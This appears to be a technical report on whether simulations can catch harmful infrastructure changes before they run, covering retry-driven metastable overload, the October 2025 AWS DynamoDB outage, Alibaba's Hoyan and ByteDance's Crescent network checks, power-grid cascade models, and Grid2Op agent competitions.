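Like retries, an empty cache can sustain an overload. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. A cache, which stores recent answers, handles 90% of requests, so the two together can serve 3,000 a second. If the cache loses its contents, the database receives all 3,000 and replies too late for the application to refill the cache. Draining a region could have a similar effect if the caches elsewhere hold little of the diverted users' data.

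A gate that measures only load and delay could miss cases that do not look like overload. At a gaming platform that Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied, for example, the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

### How well models predict the tipping point

A model can represent retries with two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) calculates how likely each number is to rise or fall from every combination of the two. The system recovers if both tend to fall, but beyond a certain point both tend to rise and the system gets stuck in overload.

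The paper's main example is a server that can process 10 requests a second and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and up to three retries. A simulated surge raised the load to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds. Ten minutes after the surge ended, the queue was still full. Without retries, the same server would have cleared its queue, because a plain M/M/1 queue has no metastable state.

The server recovered quickly with arrivals limited to 8 a second. The simple safety condition would have required a limit of 2.5 a second, because with three retries each request can be sent up to four times. That condition assumes the worst case, while a simulation can find how much traffic an operator has to turn away.

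Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) show in *Analyzing Metastable Failures* that a queue limit can determine whether a server recovers from a surge. Their server processes 10 requests a second but normally receives only 5, with a five-second timeout and up to five retries. They raised the load to 15 requests a second for ten minutes. When the queue could hold 150 requests, the server stayed overloaded after the surge. With a limit of 35, it recovered. A queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so requests at the back always time out, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. A server running at half its capacity can therefore be vulnerable to lasting overload, so a gate needs data on queue limits as well as load.

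Habibi and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a real system, a database replicated across three machines that could process about 40 requests a second. They sent it 30 requests a second, raised the load for one minute, then returned it to 30. Clients timed out after one second and retried up to three times. The model predicted that a surge above 35.5 requests a second could cause a lasting failure, and the threshold on the real machines was 35.7.

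Those surges reached only about 89% of capacity. A gate that checked only whether load would stay below capacity would have allowed them, as it would the traffic move at 90%. Agreement was similar for larger requests, which the database processes more slowly. But this was a small system with one kind of trigger, and its processing speed was an input to the model. A model of a website with hundreds of interacting services could be wrong in far more ways.

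Small errors in a simulation matter because a slight difference in the size or length of a disruption can determine whether a system recovers. Huang and colleagues cut the processing power of a database's main server for ten seconds. The database recovered from a 78% cut but not from an 80% cut. It did recover when the 80% cut lasted only nine seconds. In the failed run, useful work fell by about 90% and stayed there.

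Isaacs and colleagues compared their simulator with an emulation on real cloud machines. In the same scenario, both failed to recover after a surge, but retries then made up a 20% higher share of requests in the emulation, and the team had not yet found out why. With errors of that size, a gate cannot reliably predict whether the system would recover from a borderline move, so it should refuse or escalate such moves.

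The gate should also simulate the move, the return to normal and the minutes after that. A simulation that stops when the move ends can show high delay but not whether the agent could undo the damage. The starting state also matters, because the example agent acts in response to a region that is already producing errors, and some of the traffic it moves may be retries.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

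Late on 19 October 2025, an automated system deleted the internet address of AWS's DynamoDB database service in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order.

One program regularly writes plans that list which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three others, called enactors, put the plans into effect in DNS, the internet's address directory. An enactor checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one. That night one enactor ran unusually slowly while another applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow enactor's check was now out of date, so it didn't stop the enactor from overwriting the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted that old plan, which left the address record empty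 and blocked further automatic updates.

Staff restored the record at 2:25 AM Pacific time, after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the outage continued. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, can start a new one only on a physical server with a current lease, which shows that a central manager has checked the server recently. The checks depend on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring while it was down. When DynamoDB came back, the manager tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. Attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue.

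AWS calls this state "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 AM they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 AM every server had a lease.

The backlog then moved to the system that sends network settings to new virtual machines. Some machines entered service before their settings arrived, so their health checks failed and then succeeded again. As a result, an automatic system repeatedly removed working capacity and put it back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which caused traffic to be moved automatically out of whole zones. Some customers' remaining capacity could not carry the load. Engineers switched off these automatic moves at 9:36 AM, and AWS says the event ended at 2:20 PM.

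A load simulation would almost certainly not have revealed the deleted address, because no queue had overflowed and the fault depended on the order of a few steps. A tester would have had to vary that order to find the fault, for example by pausing one enactor halfway through a plan.

The lease failure is much better suited to simulation because it consists of a queue, a timeout and retries. Suppose, using invented figures, that a manager can renew 200 leases a second and abandons an attempt after 300 seconds. It can renew 60,000 leases in that time, so it would recover if that many expired at once, but not if 100,000 did. AWS has not published the real figures, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for the actual failure. The alternating health check results would have been harder to predict, because the simulator would have had to include the delay before network settings took effect.

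The simulator would also have needed to run a scenario in which leases across the fleet expire together. AWS already tested this system at large scale but afterwards promised more tests of lease recovery, which suggests that the earlier tests did not cover it well enough. AWS also promised to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. This hard limit would help even when nobody had foreseen the cause.

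Prediction tools existed by then. In May 2025, Isaacs and colleagues, several of them at AWS, had presented one they were already applying to AWS services. AWS did not say whether anyone had modelled the lease manager.

### Load tests and fault injection

Tests on running software can catch what a model leaves out, but they take longer and can do harm themselves.

| Method | What it can reveal | Typical time | Main risk |
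|---|---|---|---|
| Queueing model | Loads and settings at which overload may sustain itself | Seconds | A false pass, because the model averages out many details |
| Simulation of individual requests | How queues, timeouts and retries develop over time | Minutes | A false pass, because the simulator omits real software and machines |
| Synthetic load test on a copy of the system | Limits of the real software | Hours to days | Artificial requests may be easier to serve than real ones |
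| Load test on live traffic | Limits with real users, caches and databases | Hours | An outage for users |
| Fault injection | Whether backups and recovery work after a failure | Hours | An outage, if run on the live system |

A synthetic load test sends artificial requests to the real software. Alvaro and colleagues say one test can take a day or more to set up and run, so engineers cannot try every combination of settings. Isaacs and colleagues therefore use the queueing model to search thousands of combinations, simulate a few dozen, and emulate or stress-test the most worrying. Operators told them that a model's prediction has little practical value until a test on the real system confirms it.

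A live test can reproduce part of the traffic move. If engineers send all of one region's traffic to two-thirds of its servers, those servers run at 90% while the other regions operate as usual. This would test the servers under real requests, but not a database that the whole region shares, because the region's total traffic has not changed.

A load test can itself cause a metastable failure. Huang and colleagues describe a peak load test that Twitter ran on a busy day on a mature core service, which engineers stress-tested regularly. The extra load lengthened the request queue, which filled the memory. The software then spent more time clearing unused memory (garbage collection) and less time handling requests, so the queue grew further. Operators reduced the load in several steps, but the share of successful requests stayed under target even after the load fell below its pre-test level.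 The service recovered only after a restart.

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose, for example by stopping a server or slowing a connection, to see how the rest of the system responds. AWS's guidance for companies that run AI agents, *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, recommends running such experiments at least monthly, outside the live system, and blocking a release if a test fails. Engineers should decide beforehand which backup should take over, how much loss of service is acceptable and how long recovery may take. The limit on recovery time would catch a metastable failure. The guidance gives no figures on how many outages the experiments prevent.

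Simulating faults is faster than injecting them into a running system. *Procrustes-Bering-Sheaft* (Krasnovsky, 2026) presents a pre-release check that runs "virtual crash tests" on a map of which services call each other. The check switches off services and connections in the map at random, estimates how often a user's request would still succeed, and can block the release if the estimate is below target.

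Krasnovsky tested the map against a demonstration shop in six states, one healthy and five with a deliberate fault. A version that checked only whether each service was reachable wrongly predicted success in two. After he listed the calls that must succeed, the predictions were correct for all six. The gate then compared two ways to add one spare copy of a service to a weakened design. One left estimated availability at 93.5%, below the 95% target, and the other raised it to 98.0%.

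But the model treats every service as either working or stopped, with no queues, overload or gradual recovery. When the example agent drains a region, every service in the other two is still working, so this kind of gate could allow the move at any level of traffic.

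## Has simulating network changes prevented outages?

Alibaba, the Chinese online retail and cloud company, has simulated planned changes to its global network since 2018. Its simulator, Hoyan, probably has the longest detailed public record of any simulator used to vet network changes. The record gives good reason to think Hoyan prevents outages, but Alibaba's figures cannot show how many.

### How one wrong line can overload distant links

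A router looks up the destination of each piece of data in a table of routes to find which neighbour to send it to next. It builds this table from its neighbours' announcements, each of which offers to carry traffic for a block of internet addresses. The router's configuration, a text file that can run to thousands of lines, determines which announcements it accepts, which it prefers when several cover the same addresses, and which it passes on.

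Routers pass on their choices to other routers, so one edit can change the routes used on another continent. A faulty configuration line may reject an announcement that gives distant users their only path to a service, or prefer one that sends a whole region's traffic over a link too small for it. *Evaluating Agentic Configuration Repair for Computer Networks* (Asadli, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) used 231 faulty configurations based on real network maps. The faults affected less than 1% of the lines on average but broke up to half of the network's required behaviours.

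*New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a near miss at Alibaba. An operator wanted to move traffic for certain IPv6 addresses from one internet provider to another, but typed "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix". On the make of router involved, "ip-prefix" checks only addresses in the older IPv4 format and lets every IPv6 address through. A test of only the listed addresses would have passed, because their traffic would have moved as planned. But the rest of the IPv6 traffic would have moved too, and the simulation showed that it would overload the links to the new provider.

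### How Hoyan checks a change

1. Hoyan builds a model of the current network. Every day it reads the live configurations, the map of links, the routes that enter from outside and the traffic flows.
2. It applies the planned change to the model. A plan typically contains a few hundred to a few thousand lines of commands.
3. It computes every router's routes. The simulated routers exchange announcements in rounds until none has anything new to send, which takes at most 20 rounds on Alibaba's network.
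4. It follows the traffic flows through the new routes and adds up the load on every link.
5. It compares the result with the operator's intention, written in a formal language. An operator might require that certain traffic moves from path A to path B, that no link is overloaded and that all other routes stay the same. If the result breaks a rule, Hoyan lists routes or flows that break it.

At the end of 2024, the network had more than 2,000 routers and carried billions of flows. Many flows match the same routes on every router and so follow the same path. Hoyan simulates only one flow from each group, which cuts the number of flows to simulate by a factor of about a hundred. On ten servers, computing the routes takes 6.6 minutes and computing the traffic takes 3.6 minutes. Checking the rules for routes usually adds less than a minute.

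Ten minutes is short enough for planned maintenance but too long for an agent that has to respond to a fault within seconds. The model of the current network can also be hours old when a check begins, so it might not include recent link failures.

### What happened to Alibaba's incidents

Yuan and colleagues give only orders of magnitude because the exact numbers are confidential. Each week, automated systems request hundreds of checks for low-risk changes, and people request tens for high-risk ones. Their main claim is that Hoyan prevents tens of incidents a year. Elsewhere in the paper, they say more cautiously that it finds tens of risks a year, some of which could have led to severe incidents, so not every risk it finds is an outage prevented.

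In 2024, incorrect commands accounted for 37.5% of these risks and flawed plans for 34.4%. Another 15.6% came from mistakes already in the network that would have caused harm only after the change. These existing mistakes are the strongest argument for simulation, because a reviewer could read the whole plan and find nothing wrong.

In one such case, operators planned to move traffic onto a new part of the network by deleting a blocking rule from two routers. Both routers should have had a second rule allowing the new route, but one did not. The missing rule had no effect while the blocking rule was in place. After the deletion, that router would have sent its traffic through the other router and overloaded a link.

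The best-known figure is misconfiguration's share of Alibaba's network incidents, which fell from 56% to 5%. A share can also fall because other kinds of incident become more common. Suppose that 56 of every 100 incidents originally came from misconfiguration and 44 from other causes:

| Change in other incidents | Misconfiguration incidents at a 5% share | Fall from 56 |
|---|---|---|
| None (44) | about 2 | 96% |
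| Tripled, like the number of routers (132) | about 7 | 88% |
| 24 times as many (about 1,060) | 56 | none |

Other incidents would have had to increase 24-fold to explain the whole drop, which is hard to believe. So misconfiguration incidents have almost certainly fallen a lot, at least relative to the size of the network.

It is much harder to tell how much of this is due to Hoyan. Alibaba is reporting on its own tool, and there was no control group of similar changes that skipped the check. The 56% comes from a 2018 workshop paper, and much has changed since. Alibaba has been rebuilding the network since 2023, and it now carries out low-risk changes automatically, which may prevent some typing errors even without Hoyan.

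An earlier figure comes from *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020), which reports that the rate of incidents triggered by updates fell by more than half in 2019, Hoyan's second year. This is also a before-and-after comparison, but it covers a shorter period, which leaves less room for other explanations. A rate is also more informative than a share because it does not depend on how many other kinds of incident occurred.

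The individual cases are the most convincing evidence because each shows a specific mistake and the damage it would have done. Even in these cases, a staged rollout might have revealed the problem before it became serious.

### Missed changes and false alarms

Yuan and colleagues attribute the remaining 5% to settings that Hoyan does not model, such as the maximum size of a data packet. They also describe a false pass, in which an operator correctly specified what a change should do but forgot to specify that nothing else should change. Hoyan approved the plan, but it altered other routes and the operators had to undo it. Even a perfect simulation would have passed the change, because no rule prohibited altering other routes. Alibaba now adds such a rule by default.

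The evidence on false alarms is weaker. Ye and colleagues wrote in 2020 that Hoyan had produced no false alarms or false passes in the previous year, but the 2025 paper gives no rate for either. The percentages for 2024 are consistent with a total of 32 risks, and a hundred checks a week is about 5,000 a year. If Hoyan wrongly rejected just 1% of harmless changes, it would raise about 50 false alarms a year, more than the number of real risks. Experts have to find the cause of each rejection by hand, which sometimes delays a change by days when the violation is complicated.

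### Comparing the prediction with the live network

Hoyan's early predictions were poor. Ye and colleagues found that for half of the address blocks, at most 50% of the simulated routes matched the real tables. The main reason was that routers from different makers handle the same instruction differently. For example, if an announcement matches none of a router's rules, some makers' routers accept it and others reject it. This difference alone potentially affected 83% of the devices in Alibaba's network. One wrong guess in the model also affects every router further along, because they all receive the wrong announcements.

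Makers rarely document such behaviour fully, so Alibaba uses Hoyan to look for it. Every day, Hoyan simulates the current network and compares the predicted load on every link and the predicted routes on every router with measurements. The monitoring system lacks some details of the routes, so Hoyan also queries the routers directly about the most important addresses.

When the predicted load on a link is far off, for example by more than 10% of the link's capacity, engineers pick a large flow on that link and follow it from router to router until the simulated and real paths diverge. In one case, the real load on a link was much higher than predicted. The simulated router split its traffic between two equally good paths, but the real router sent it all along one. The real router's manufacturer gave paths of a certain type a routing cost of zero, which no other manufacturer in the network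 did. The engineers added this behavior to the model.

Six months after the comparisons began, 95% of address blocks had fully accurate routes. But the work does not end, as the causes of error that Alibaba found between September 2022 and March 2023 show:

| Source of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong or missing monitoring data | 54% |
| Mistakes in preparing the data for the simulator | 19% |
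| The simulation itself, including makers' differences | 19% |
| Unknown | 8% |

More than half of the errors came from the data, not the simulator. A digital twin can therefore be wrong about the network's current state as well as its future state, and a better model of routers would not fix that. The daily comparison measures this part of the reality gap directly. It is a weaker measure of the model's accuracy after a change, when routers may behave in new ways. Alibaba partly addresses this by rerunning the simulation after some changes and comparing it with the live network, so that operators can undo a change if its results differ from the prediction.

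Few organisations can manage this much upkeep. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried Batfish, a widely used open-source simulator, on 1,500 router configurations from Google's network. Batfish could not fully read any of them because they used features it does not support. In a test with three routers, it predicted that some data would not arrive, but the router maker's real software delivered all of it. Batfish had ignored an address because two lines of the configuration came in an order it was not built to handle.

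The same team surveyed 30 network engineers, mostly recruited through online forums, and found that only 30% had ever tried such tools. Alibaba's results therefore show what a simulator can do when a dedicated team supports it, and a company that installs a generic one should expect weaker results.

### Emulation with the makers' own software

Emulation runs the device makers' real software, so there is no need to model how each maker's devices behave. Microsoft built CrystalNet, an early large-scale emulator, for its Azure cloud. According to *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017), the system loads live configurations into virtual copies of the routers and can start thousands of them within minutes. Engineers then rehearse a change with the same tools they use on the real network.

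The case for emulation was especially strong at Microsoft because many of its outages came from faulty router software. According to The Register's *Microsoft reveals network simulator that keeps Azure alive* (2017), such bugs caused about six times as many outages as human error did. The article also says Microsoft designed CrystalNet to help prevent nearly 70% of the bugs that cause downtime, but that figure is a goal rather than a measured result.

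Microsoft reports one success in detail. Its engineers moved the networks that connect nearby data centres to a new design while customers' traffic kept flowing, and the final plan caused no incidents. Rehearsals on the emulator had exposed several bugs in the scripts for the move. The engineers also credited this practice with preventing typing errors, a benefit that a simulator without a realistic control screen would not provide.

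The main drawback is cost. Ye and colleagues put the price of emulating one large data centre with CrystalNet at $100 an hour, and expected a global network to cost more. They also could not get virtual versions of all their routers from the makers, but Krentsel and colleagues say that all major makers now offer them.

CrystalNet saves money by emulating only the part of the network that a change can affect. It draws a boundary around the changed devices and leaves out everything beyond it. *Crescent* (Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues, 2024) found that this would not have been safe at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The method relies on routers rarely rewriting the record of which networks a route announcement has passed through, but ByteDance's routers often do. It also tends to extend the boundary towards the core of the network, while many of ByteDance's incidents spread from one data centre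 to another. The paper estimates that the method could have missed about 60% of the incidents studied.

ByteDance's own emulator, Crescent, covers every core device and a sample of the others, together less than 2% of the network. Core devices connect data centres to one another and to the outside world, and more than 90% of the incidents caused by changes had happened on them. Devices inside a data centre have standard configurations, so a few can represent the rest, but a device with an unusual setting could go untested.

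Emulation could have caught the problem behind one of ByteDance's past incidents. An operator disabled a switch's connections to take traffic off it, and later enabled them again. On this maker's switches, disabling the connections also deleted several lines of the configuration, and enabling them did not restore the lines. As a result, all the traffic took one link and severely congested it. A generic model would have missed this because it would have restored the full configuration. Crescent runs the maker's software, so it would have lost the same lines, and its comparison of routes before and after would have shown the difference.

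| | Hoyan (simulation) | Crescent (emulation) |
|---|---|---|
| What runs | A model of each router | The makers' own software |
| Coverage | The whole global network | All core devices and a sample of the rest |
| Time | About 10 minutes per check | An hour to build, 2 minutes to attach a device, about a minute of tests after each command |
| Servers | 10 | 4 |
| Load on links | Computed for every link | Not tested |
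| Main weakness | Behaviour that nobody has modelled | Overload, faulty hardware and devices outside the sample |

Gao and colleagues report that incidents per thousand changes have fallen steadily since ByteDance introduced Crescent in late 2020. The rate fell further after mid-2022, when ByteDance made the check mandatory for critical changes. This timing is consistent with Crescent preventing incidents, but only about a third of ByteDance's incidents came from changes. If the count includes the other two-thirds, the rate could have fallen simply because the number of changes grew so fast. The check was optional for almost two years, so ByteDance could have compared changes that went through Crescent with similar ones that did not, which would be much better evidence than a trend.

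Emulation is also inexact. Crescent has to rename connections, remove some security commands and reduce the maximum packet size before its virtual devices will work, so it would probably miss the same packet-size mistakes as Hoyan. An emulator also needs careful isolation. Some of Crescent's virtual devices once sent messages to the real network's monitoring system, which then falsely reported many broken links that operators spent a lot of effort investigating.

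Simulation also helps when a gate has to consider many possible conditions. A network with 1,000 links has about 166 million combinations of three failed links, far too many to emulate one by one. The 2020 version of Hoyan attached a logical condition to each route, stating which links had to be working. It could then check in about three hours whether routes across the whole network would survive any three failures. The check without failures took eight minutes.

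The same technique finds changes whose outcome depends on timing. In one plan at Alibaba, the final routes depended on which of two announcements reached a router first. Hoyan found both outcomes, but an emulator shows only one per run and might have shown the harmless one. Because the two methods have different weaknesses, an operator who can afford both should probably use simulation for load and combinations of failures, and emulation for the devices being changed.

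### Changes proposed by AI agents

The results from Alibaba and ByteDance are not evidence about AI agents. Yuan and colleagues mention language models only as a possible way to write better statements of intent. Both companies use language models in network operations, but their published systems mainly diagnose problems. For example, *Towards LLM-Based Failure Localization in Production-Scale Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Alibaba's BiAn, which works out where a failure started.

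Meta's Confucius comes closer to an agent whose actions must pass a check before they run. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a framework in which several agents plan and carry out network management tasks. It connects to Meta's existing network validation tools, and had been in operation for two years with more than 60 applications when the paper was written.

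Recent designs generally put a check between the agent and the live network. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (2026) lists trial runs in a simulator or digital twin as one possible check. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends sending every change through verification and a staged rollout, with a way to undo it. Cui, Xing and Zhang (2026), in *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop*, also recommend involving human operators. These are recommendations, not reports of results.

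Agents can also run the checks. In *Aether* (2026), agents read a description of a planned change and choose which tests to run on a digital twin. The paper uses real use cases to illustrate how this fits into an operator's release process, but does not systematically evaluate that part. Cisco says a demonstration with the telecoms company Swisscom showed that agents and a digital twin can prevent a real outage. The project began after a routine configuration change caused an outage, and a known failure is much easier to find than a new one.

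Asadli and colleagues asked AI models to repair the 231 faulty configurations, with or without a checker based on Batfish that let them test their changes. Of all the requirements that were broken before or after the repair, the checker reduced the share that were newly broken from 4.4% to 1.3% for GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. But the same checker also graded the final answers, so the experiment had no reality gap. On real routers, a change could pass the checker and still cause an outage.

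An agent that writes both the change and the statement of intent may forget the same thing in both. Alibaba's false pass happened in a similar way, with a human author. Operators can reduce this risk with rules that the agent cannot edit, such as a ban on overloaded links and a default requirement that all other routes stay the same.

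## How are cascading failures in power grids simulated?

Electricity flows through every connected path between generators and users without anyone choosing its route, and more of it takes the paths with lower impedance (opposition to current). When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to the remaining lines within a fraction of a second, before an operator can respond. If this overloads another line, protective devices disconnect that line too, and its load shifts to the lines still connected.

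### How power divides between lines

Simulators often estimate the flows with a shortcut, the DC approximation. The grid still carries alternating current. The name comes from the equations, which have the same form as those for direct current in a network of resistors. For a line between substations a and b,

flow = (θa − θb) / X

X is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. θ (theta) is the phase angle, which measures how far the voltage wave at a substation is ahead of a common reference. The power entering each substation must equal the power leaving it, so the grid can be described by a set of linear equations that a computer can solve quickly.

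For a line without resistance, the full equation is

flow = Va × Vb × sin(θa − θb) / X

where Va and Vb are the voltages at the two ends, as fractions of their normal value. The DC approximation sets both voltages to 1 and replaces the sine with the angle itself, which is accurate when the angle is small. Voltage therefore drops out of the calculation completely.

Suppose three equal lines connect a power station to a town that uses 120 megawatts (MW). Each line carries 40 MW because all three share the same two ends and therefore the same angle difference. If one fails, the other two carry 60 MW each. The split is less obvious in a large grid, but a program can calculate in advance what fraction of each line's flow would move to every other line. Under the DC approximation, these fractions depend on the grid's layout, not on how much power it carries, so they stay valid until someone switches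 a line.

### The N-1 test

The N-1 test requires a grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a generator. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, describes this test as the standard basis for designing and running power systems.

Whether the three-line grid passes depends on the lines' rating, the most power each can carry safely, and on demand:

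| Rating of each line | Demand | Load per line, all three working | Load per line after one failure | Result of one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 120 MW | 40 MW | 60 MW | All lines fail |
| 65 MW | 120 MW | 40 MW | 60 MW | The grid survives |
| 65 MW | 132 MW | 44 MW | 66 MW | All lines fail |

If each line can carry 65 MW, a gate could run a variance scenario with 10% more demand, which puts 44 MW on each line, and a separate cascade scenario in which one line fails at normal demand, which puts 60 MW on each remaining line. Both scenarios pass. But if a line fails when demand is 10% higher, each remaining line must carry 66 MW, and the town loses power.

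The separate tests overstate the safety margin. Demand can rise by 62% before any line reaches its limit when all three are working, but by only 8% when one is out. A gate therefore has to simulate failures at high demand as well as at normal demand.

The simulation also has to run the N-1 test on the grid as it would be after the proposed action. Suppose an agent wants to take one of the three 65 MW lines out of service for maintenance at normal demand. The other two would carry 60 MW each, so neither would be overloaded. But if one of those then failed, the last line would have to carry all 120 MW, which would overload it and black out the town.

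### Following a cascade

The N-1 test shows whether a failure overloads anything. To estimate how far the damage would spread, a basic cascade simulator repeats the same calculation:

1. Apply the proposed action and remove the element that fails first.
2. Check whether the grid has split into separate islands. In each island, match generation to demand by adjusting generators or cutting off users.
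3. Solve the flows.
4. Disconnect every line whose flow exceeds its rating.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when no line is overloaded.

The harm is the demand left without power. In the example with 132 MW of demand, each of the two surviving lines carries 66 MW, which is above its 65 MW rating, so the simulator disconnects both and the town loses all its power. If an automatic scheme had first cut off 2 MW of demand, each line would have carried 65 MW and the town would have kept the other 130 MW. The result of a cascade simulation can therefore depend heavily on what the modeller assumes happens in the seconds between an overload and a disconnection.

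Large cascades often start slowly. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) used the DC method on a model of the western US grid. Every cascade that grew into a large blackout began with a quiet period in which few lines failed, the damage stayed in one area and little demand was lost. The paper concludes that operators could stop most blackouts by acting in time. A gate should also keep simulating until the cascade ends, because the first few rounds of a large blackout can look minor.

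### The main families of cascade model

| Family | What it calculates | Main omission |
|---|---|---|
| Topological | Which parts of the grid remain connected | The physics of power flow |
| DC, such as OPA | Power on each line after each failure | Voltage and timing |
| AC, such as AC OPA and the Manchester model | Power and voltage after each failure | What happens between one steady state and the next |
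| Dynamic, such as COSMIC | Generators, voltages and protective devices over time | Any protective device that nobody has programmed |

OPA adds a slow process to the basic loop. *An Interaction Model for Simulation and Mitigation of Cascading Failures* (2014) explains that OPA simulates blackouts in a grid where demand keeps growing and engineers respond to failures. OPA is meant to show how blackout risk develops over years, so a gate would need only the fast part, which follows one cascade. A later version of OPA uses the full AC equations.

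The AC power-flow equations include voltage, but the solver sometimes finds no solution. This may indicate a real voltage collapse or only a numerical problem, and the modeller has to decide how to treat it.

*Dynamic Modeling of Cascading Failure in Power Systems* (Song, Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues, 2014) introduced COSMIC, a simulator of how a grid changes over time. It uses differential equations to describe how generators speed up, slow down and adjust their output. It also models relays, which measure current, voltage or frequency and disconnect equipment when a limit is passed. Each relay has a timer, so a brief spike does not trigger it. When a relay disconnects equipment, COSMIC updates the grid and continues the simulation from that moment.

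This detail requires more assumptions. Song and colleagues simulated the same two line failures in a small test grid under four assumptions about how users' demand responds to voltage. Under two of them, the solver failed for part of the grid, and COSMIC counted that part as blacked out.

Dynamic models are also slow. *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Dai, Preece and Panteli, 2022) reports that simulating 1,000 double failures in a grid with 200 buses (substations or other connection points) took 14.8 hours on a desktop computer, or about 53 seconds each. A grid with 2,000 buses has more than two million possible double failures. Simulating them all would take over three years, even if each still took only 53 seconds.

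*Cascading Contingency Analysis of Modern Power Systems Using a Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) still recomputes the power flows with the DC approximation at every stage, but it gives each overloaded line a probability of failing instead of always disconnecting it.

### How well the models agree

Song and colleagues compared COSMIC with a simple DC model and found that the two models' results tended to be similar in the early stages of a cascade but differed substantially later.

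Dai and colleagues simulated 1,000 double failures with both a dynamic model and a DC model of the same 200-bus grid. The DC model produced longer cascades, with more failed lines, partly because it disconnects all overloaded lines at once. Real relays disconnect the most heavily overloaded line first, and automatic systems may then cut demand or adjust generators in time to save the others. But the DC model underestimated small losses of demand, because it misses the brief swings in frequency that cause automatic systems to cut users off. A safety check that uses a DC model can therefore be too strict about line failures and too lenient about small power cuts in the same run.

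An appendix to *Load Oscillating Attacks of Smart Grids* (2021) compares COSMIC with four other simulators and with historical data, using 1,200 double failures in a standard test grid. The simulators' estimates differed more for the probability of medium and large blackouts than for the probability of small ones.

Comparisons with real blackouts are mostly statistical. In historical records, small blackouts are common and very large ones are rare, but much less rare than a bell curve would imply. Real cascades also tend to speed up in their early stages. The AC model in *Failure Probability Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reproduces both patterns, although the paper notes that its results cannot be compared directly with historical data from other grids. OPA has been tested more directly, by comparing its results on a 1,553-bus model of the western US grid with historical statistics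 from the same grid. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) describes this earlier validation and extends the comparison to how far failures spread.

Matching the distribution of blackout sizes is fairly weak evidence that a model's mechanism is right, because different mechanisms can produce the same distribution. In OPA, the distribution arises because growing demand and repairs keep pushing the grid towards a critical point. *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) argues that there is too little statistical evidence for this in real grids, and that the distribution may instead come from the very unequal sizes of the cities the grid supplies. A model with the wrong mechanism could match the record and still be wrong about the effect of a particular switching action.

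A simulator would be more convincing if it reproduced specific blackouts step by step. Dai and colleagues say that few simulators can be compared with a particular historical cascade, because complete data are rare and often confidential. They also say it is unclear whether tuning a simulator to one past blackout makes it better at predicting others.

The agreement about early stages matters most for a gate. The gate could refuse any action that would leave the grid vulnerable to a cascade from a single failure, without relying on the estimate of the cascade's eventual size. But this works only if the cascade starts with an overloaded line.

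### Grid2Op and agents that test their own actions

RTE, the French grid operator, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network to test whether AI agents could help operate a grid. Most entrants used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the organisers needed a simulated grid because an agent cannot learn this way on a real one. They built Grid2Op, an open-source simulator.

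In the 2022 version, the grid has 118 substations, 186 lines and 62 generators. Every five minutes of simulated time, the agent can rearrange the connections at a substation, change the output of generators, or charge and discharge storage. Rearranging connections is attractive because it can steer power away from an overloaded line, and no generator has to be paid to change its output. But *Action Set Based Policy Optimization for Safe Power Grid Management* (2021) counts more than 70,000 possible arrangements in the 2020 competition, even though an agent could change only one substation at a time.

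An agent can call a function named "simulate" before it acts. The function applies a candidate action to a forecast of the next step and returns the result. If the action would overload a line, the agent can discard it and try another. This works much like a simulation gate, except that the agent decides whether to run the simulation and how to respond to the result. An independent gate would have to run the same check outside the agent's control.

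The competitions showed that agents can keep a simulated grid running. The 2019 grid had only 20 lines and five generators, and the winners combined reinforcement learning with imitation of existing solutions. The 2020 grid was much more complex. According to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022), a leading team first used simple expert rules to cut the possible actions to 1,000, then trained a neural network with millions of parameters to choose among them.

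Later papers are more critical. *State and Action Factorization in Power Grids* (2024) points out that all the solutions severely restricted the available actions, and that some left decisions about generators to standard optimisation software. *RL2Grid* (2025) adds that each team chose its own inputs and small set of actions, often without explaining why. This makes it hard to tell how much of a good score came from learning and how much from the choice of actions.

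The "simulate" check depends on an accurate demand forecast. In the three-line example, suppose an agent tests a plan to switch off one 65 MW line when forecast demand is 120 MW. The simulation shows 60 MW on each remaining line, so the plan passes. If actual demand is 9% above the forecast, each line carries 65.4 MW and both are overloaded. If demand often exceeds the agent's forecasts by 9%, the agent should run the check at 131 MW, where the plan fails.

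Looking only one step ahead is another limitation, because a plan that is safe for the next five minutes may leave the grid badly arranged for the evening peak. The task may also be easier than it would be in practice, since *RL2Grid* describes Grid2Op's demand and generation data as realistic but generated under ideal conditions.

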